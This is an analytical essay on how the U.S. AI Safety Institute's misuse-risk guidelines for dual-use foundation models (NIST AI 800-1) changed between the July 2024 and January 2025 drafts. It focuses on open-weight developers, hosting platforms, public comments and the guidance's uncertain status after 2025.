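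Whether the report shows marginal risk from AI depends on how that risk is defined. If it includes only new capabilities for attackers, the report shows little. But the NCSC also said that AI had made attacks faster, cheaper, larger in scale and more persistent, and AISI's recommendation 1.2.1 counts lower cost and greater scale as added risk. By that definition, the attacks are evidence of marginal risk from AI, though not yet of how much comes from open models in particular. They also provide almost no evidence about biological weapons.

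## What the second draft changed and what became of the guidance

The U.S. AI Safety Institute released a second draft of NIST AI 800-1 on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of president. The new draft kept the seven objectives and cut the 21 practices to 20, but rewrote most of the passages that matter to developers of open-weight models. NIST wrote in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* that it had updated the text to support "proportional application" of the guidelines to open model developers.

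| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 | Effect on an open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk | Compare with an attacker's "alternative resources" (1.2.1) | The whole document applies to "the marginal risk" (Scope; 1.3.2) | Clearer, though AISI did not fix the baseline |
| Small developers | May substitute other practices | Practices "may vary depending on the size and resources of the developer" (Scope) | Helpful, but with no list of lighter steps |
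| Theft | "Manage the risks of model theft" (Objective 3) | Protect from unauthorized access "(if necessary)" (Objective 3) | Easier to set aside for a model meant for release |
| Limits on risk | A threshold for each threat profile (2.1) | Match capabilities to "appropriate risk mitigations" (2.1) | More freedom, and less for outsiders to check |
| Red teams | "Rely on" independent external experts (4.2.3) | Independence is one factor among several (4.2.2) | Cheaper but weaker tests |
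| Release | "Only pursue deployments where misuse risk is adequately managed" (5.3) | "Adopt appropriate deployment strategies" (5.3) | A softer rule |
| Publishing weights | Consider "when it is appropriate" (Appendix B) | Consider an API first, then the weights (Appendix B) | Advice on how to release as well as whether to |
| After release | Consider "mechanisms other than" normal monitoring (6.1.6) | Keep a "feedback mechanism" and work with hosts (Appendix B) | A first concrete step |

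### Marginal risk

In the first draft, AISI asked developers to compare a model with an attacker's alternatives in only one recommendation, about impact. In the second, it moved the idea to the scope section, which made marginal risk the measure for the rest of the guidance. This hardly changes the calculation, but it gives developers a better argument for skipping an expensive step.

Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success with existing tools, and a new model would raise it to 2.1%. The guidelines now apply only to the increase of 0.1 percentage points, and the developer could reasonably argue that a long red-teaming exercise would be disproportionate. No test could measure so small a difference, so in practice the developer would argue that the model resembles others already in use.

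AISI asked for better evidence on that point than it had in July. In Recommendation 1.1.4, it tells developers to find out how often people have misused similar models, how useful those models were for harmful tasks, and how well their safeguards held up. This information is more relevant than a laboratory score, but it is scarce, and scarcer still for open-weight models because nobody sees most of their use.

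The baseline remains vague. AISI wrote of tools "already available to threat actors", including existing models, without distinguishing open models from closed ones. If a closed model has a capability but reliably refuses to use it for attackers, that capability is arguably not available to them, so an open model that offers it would add risk. That seems the most natural reading, though a developer could argue for another. AISI also set no date for the baseline, so the problem of small increases adding up remains unsolved.

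### The release decision

AISI removed the July draft's first step towards a release decision, which was to set a risk limit for each threat. Under the second draft, developers should plan mitigations for each dangerous capability and consider the risk "in the context of organizational risk tolerances". They should still record, under Practice 5.3, that a deployment was within those tolerances, but defining the tolerances in advance is not one of the recommended practices.

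If a developer can't manage the risk adequately, Practice 5.3 now offers a choice between modifying the deployment and delaying it. AISI dropped the July draft's option of cancelling it. AISI made a similar edit in Appendix B, where it replaced the advice that a developer might "not develop the model at all" with advice to delay, but left "Stop developing a model" in that entry's heading.

The margin of safety also became harder to use. In July it was the gap between a model's estimated risk and the most risk the developer would tolerate, so the developer could use a shrinking gap as a reason to hold back. In January AISI redefined it as the gap between the estimated risk and the actual risk. Allowing for error in this way is sensible, but it doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk.

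The second draft's changes on benefits helped developers of open models somewhat. It dropped the July instruction to weigh benefits against risks, along with the thresholds. Under recommendation 2.1.1, developers should instead consider the costs and benefits of planned mitigations. Appendix B treats limiting access as a mitigation, so a developer could presumably count the lost benefits of open release as a cost. AISI did not state this explicitly, though a sentence on it would have been useful.

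The advice to offer a model through an API before publishing its weights is practical for anyone who can pay for the servers. A university group might run its model this way for three months, see what people ask for and fix the worst problems. But the group would learn little about what people do once they can fine-tune the model privately, which is the main thing an open release changes.

### Other actors, including the platforms

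The second draft is still mainly for initial developers, but AISI added a two-page section on the rest of the supply chain. It has entries for eight groups: compute providers, model hosting platforms, developers who adapt or deploy models, app stores and similar distributors, outside evaluators, academics, government agencies, and the public.

In the entry on hosting platforms, which covers companies such as Hugging Face, AISI suggested adopting terms of service that reduce misuse risk, and setting up systems to monitor and report evidence of misuse so that platforms can enforce those terms. Hugging Face also runs some models and applications on its own servers, so part of the entry on distributors probably applies to it as well. In that part, AISI suggested safeguards, such as filters on requests and answers, for models that people can use directly.

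Appendix B is more specific about published weights. It suggests that developers keep a channel for learning about misuse and work with hosting platforms "to address distributions that are intended to increase misuse". The July draft had almost nothing a university group could act on if someone stripped its model of refusals and reposted it. The second draft gives both the group and the platform a reason to cooperate, and gives the group a reason to have a contact there before release.

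However, platforms will have trouble applying the word "intended." A person who uploads an altered model with instructions for writing ransomware makes the purpose clear. Many others describe their versions as tools for research or fiction, and some are telling the truth. The platform would have to judge the uploader's intention or look only at what the model can do, and AISI did not advise which to do or how quickly to act.

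AISI also removed some warnings about open weights from the main text. The July draft said in 5.1.2, 6.1.6 and 6.2.3 that publishing weights limits what a developer can monitor or undo. In the January draft, Objectives 5 and 6 do not mention published weights, and the warning appears only in Appendix B. The main text now treats open and closed models more evenly, but a developer who reads only the objectives could miss the most important practical difference between the two.

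### The new appendices

The second draft adds three appendices. Appendix C describes ways to measure misuse risk, from written questions to laboratory experiments in which novices follow a model's advice. It separates tests that resemble a real attack from tests that can only rank models against each other. It also notes that a model that fails at one step of a task is unlikely to complete the whole task, which gives small developers an inexpensive way to rule out some dangers.

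Appendix D applies the guidelines to chemical and biological misuse, and Appendix E to cyber misuse. Appendix D describes sample attackers, such as a lone actor with little expertise and a scientist with a doctorate in a relevant field. AISI also gave small developers their clearest relief there, by stating that detailed threat profiles are "primarily necessary" when a model may advance the frontier of what malicious actors can do. For other models, a comparison with similar models will typically be enough.

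In the July draft, the equivalent shortcut, recommendation 4.1.2, covered every kind of misuse. AISI removed it from Practice 4.1 in the January draft, so it is stated that plainly only in the appendix, where it is limited to chemistry and biology.

Appendix D also makes government agencies responsible for supplying information about attackers that private developers lack. This would fill the largest gap in a small laboratory's knowledge if agencies were willing to brief it. AISI warned in a note that some cross-references in the appendix might not match the main text, which may mean it finished the draft in a hurry.

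### Whether the comments caused the changes

Hugging Face's filings from earlier in 2024 favoured a larger role for platforms, intermediate stages between closed and open, and structured ways to report flaws. The January draft touches on all three, but the evidence doesn't support crediting the company's September comment for this.

NIST credited feedback from more than 70 experts in industry, academia and civil society, and many of them wanted the same things. The AI Alliance had urged NIST to adopt the marginal-risk standard in NTIA's report. Abbate and Lekas, writing for SIIA, had asked AISI to cover the whole chain from developer to deployer. Mozilla wanted requirements scaled to a project's size. Several organisations had asked for each of the largest changes, so a match between one organisation's request and a change is not good evidence that the organisation influenced NIST.

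The AI Alliance later wrote that NIST had "adopted many of our recommendations". The second draft does match many of them, but that doesn't prove they caused the changes. AISI had asked the public about forms of release and supply-chain partners when it published the first draft, so it was already considering both before any comments arrived. The comments as a whole very likely influenced the text, but how much of that was due to Hugging Face can't be determined from the two drafts.

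### What commenters still wanted in March 2025

The second comment period ran until 15 March 2025. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties nonprofit, called the new draft "a marked improvement" and welcomed its advice for actors other than developers, then asked for three things.

CDT wanted developers to consult independent experts when drawing up threat profiles, designing tests and red-teaming, and to let independent evaluators test a model before deployment. It argued that employees, unlike outsiders, have an interest in the result. The change would have restored much of what AISI had removed on red-teaming since July. CDT also wanted the experts to include social scientists, since they know more than engineers about, for example, how people make and spread abusive images. The case for independence is strong, particularly before an open release, though the cost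 remains a problem for small developers.

CDT's second request was that AISI explain the purpose of each document it asks for, because a record for internal use needs a different format from one for the public. It suggested that hosting platforms such as Hugging Face could set norms for documenting misuse risk, as they had for describing models. This idea is promising because a platform can give a standard form to every developer who uploads a model, including those who will never read a NIST publication, though a form can't ensure that the answers are true.

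CDT's last concern was privacy. AISI had told developers to protect users' privacy while monitoring for misuse, and CDT wanted it to recommend techniques that show the developer only anonymised, aggregated information. Such techniques are useful for closed models and hosted services but make no difference to an open model on a private computer.

The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) listed five changes. The most important was that companies should decide what level of risk is unacceptable before they measure it. A company that has spent a year on a model and then gets a worrying result will be tempted to decide that the result is tolerable, and a limit written down beforehand makes that harder. AISI had included such limits in July and should have kept them. A company could still have chosen a generous limit, but outsiders could have seen whether the company kept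 to it.

The center also asked for an appendix showing deployment strategies at different levels of access and openness. AISI had mentioned limited audiences and API trials, but it did not explain in detail the options between an API and a public download, such as giving the weights only to approved researchers. Such an appendix would probably have helped open-weight developers more than any other addition. The remaining requests were for clearer rules on sharing documents, a promise not to retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns, and reports of security incidents even when no misuse followed.

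A May 2026 version of Hugging Face's list of policy papers includes no response to the second draft. The list does include a March 2025 comment on the European Union's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the company also answered the White House's request for ideas for an AI Action Plan that month (Hugging Face, 2025). It may have been satisfied with the new draft, or it may have thought that the new administration would make its decisions elsewhere.

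### From draft guidance to an uncertain status

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. This removed the instruction that had led to the guidelines but did not make them unlawful or unusable. The U.S. AI Safety Institute had also cited the National AI Initiative Act and a national security memorandum of October 2024, and had copied the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model into its glossary. NIST's *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* (2025) cited a general statute on NIST's functions alongside the order. NIST updated its announcement on 4 February, after the revocation, and left the comment period open.

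But the guidance had lost its political support. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, ordering officials to review what agencies had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy of promoting American AI leadership. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center kept working on cyber, biological and chemical risks but put more emphasis on testing models and helping industry develop voluntary standards.

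The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, left the choice between open and closed release to developers and called on the government to create a supportive environment for open models. It also gave CAISI a part in evaluating the most capable systems for national security risks. The second draft had similarly left decisions to developers, since it was voluntary and let each one judge its own risk tolerance. But the plan did not tell developers how to decide, as NIST AI 800-1 was meant to.

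No final version of the guidelines has been found, nor has a notice withdrawing or replacing them. In March 2026 NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) still listed the second public draft and invited comments by a deadline that had passed a year earlier. NIST had last updated that page on 17 January 2025, so the listing may reflect neglect more than a decision to keep the draft active.

By June 2026 NIST had published two later documents on related subjects in the AI 800 series: AI 800-3, on the statistics of evaluating language models, and AI 800-4, on the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after deployment. They address problems that AISI had raised under Objectives 4 and 6. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported in May that NIST and CAISI were also developing sets of security controls for generative, predictive and agentic AI systems. Those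 controls are meant to protect AI systems from attackers and could help a developer keep a model from being stolen, but a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights would probably still have to work from the January 2025 draft.
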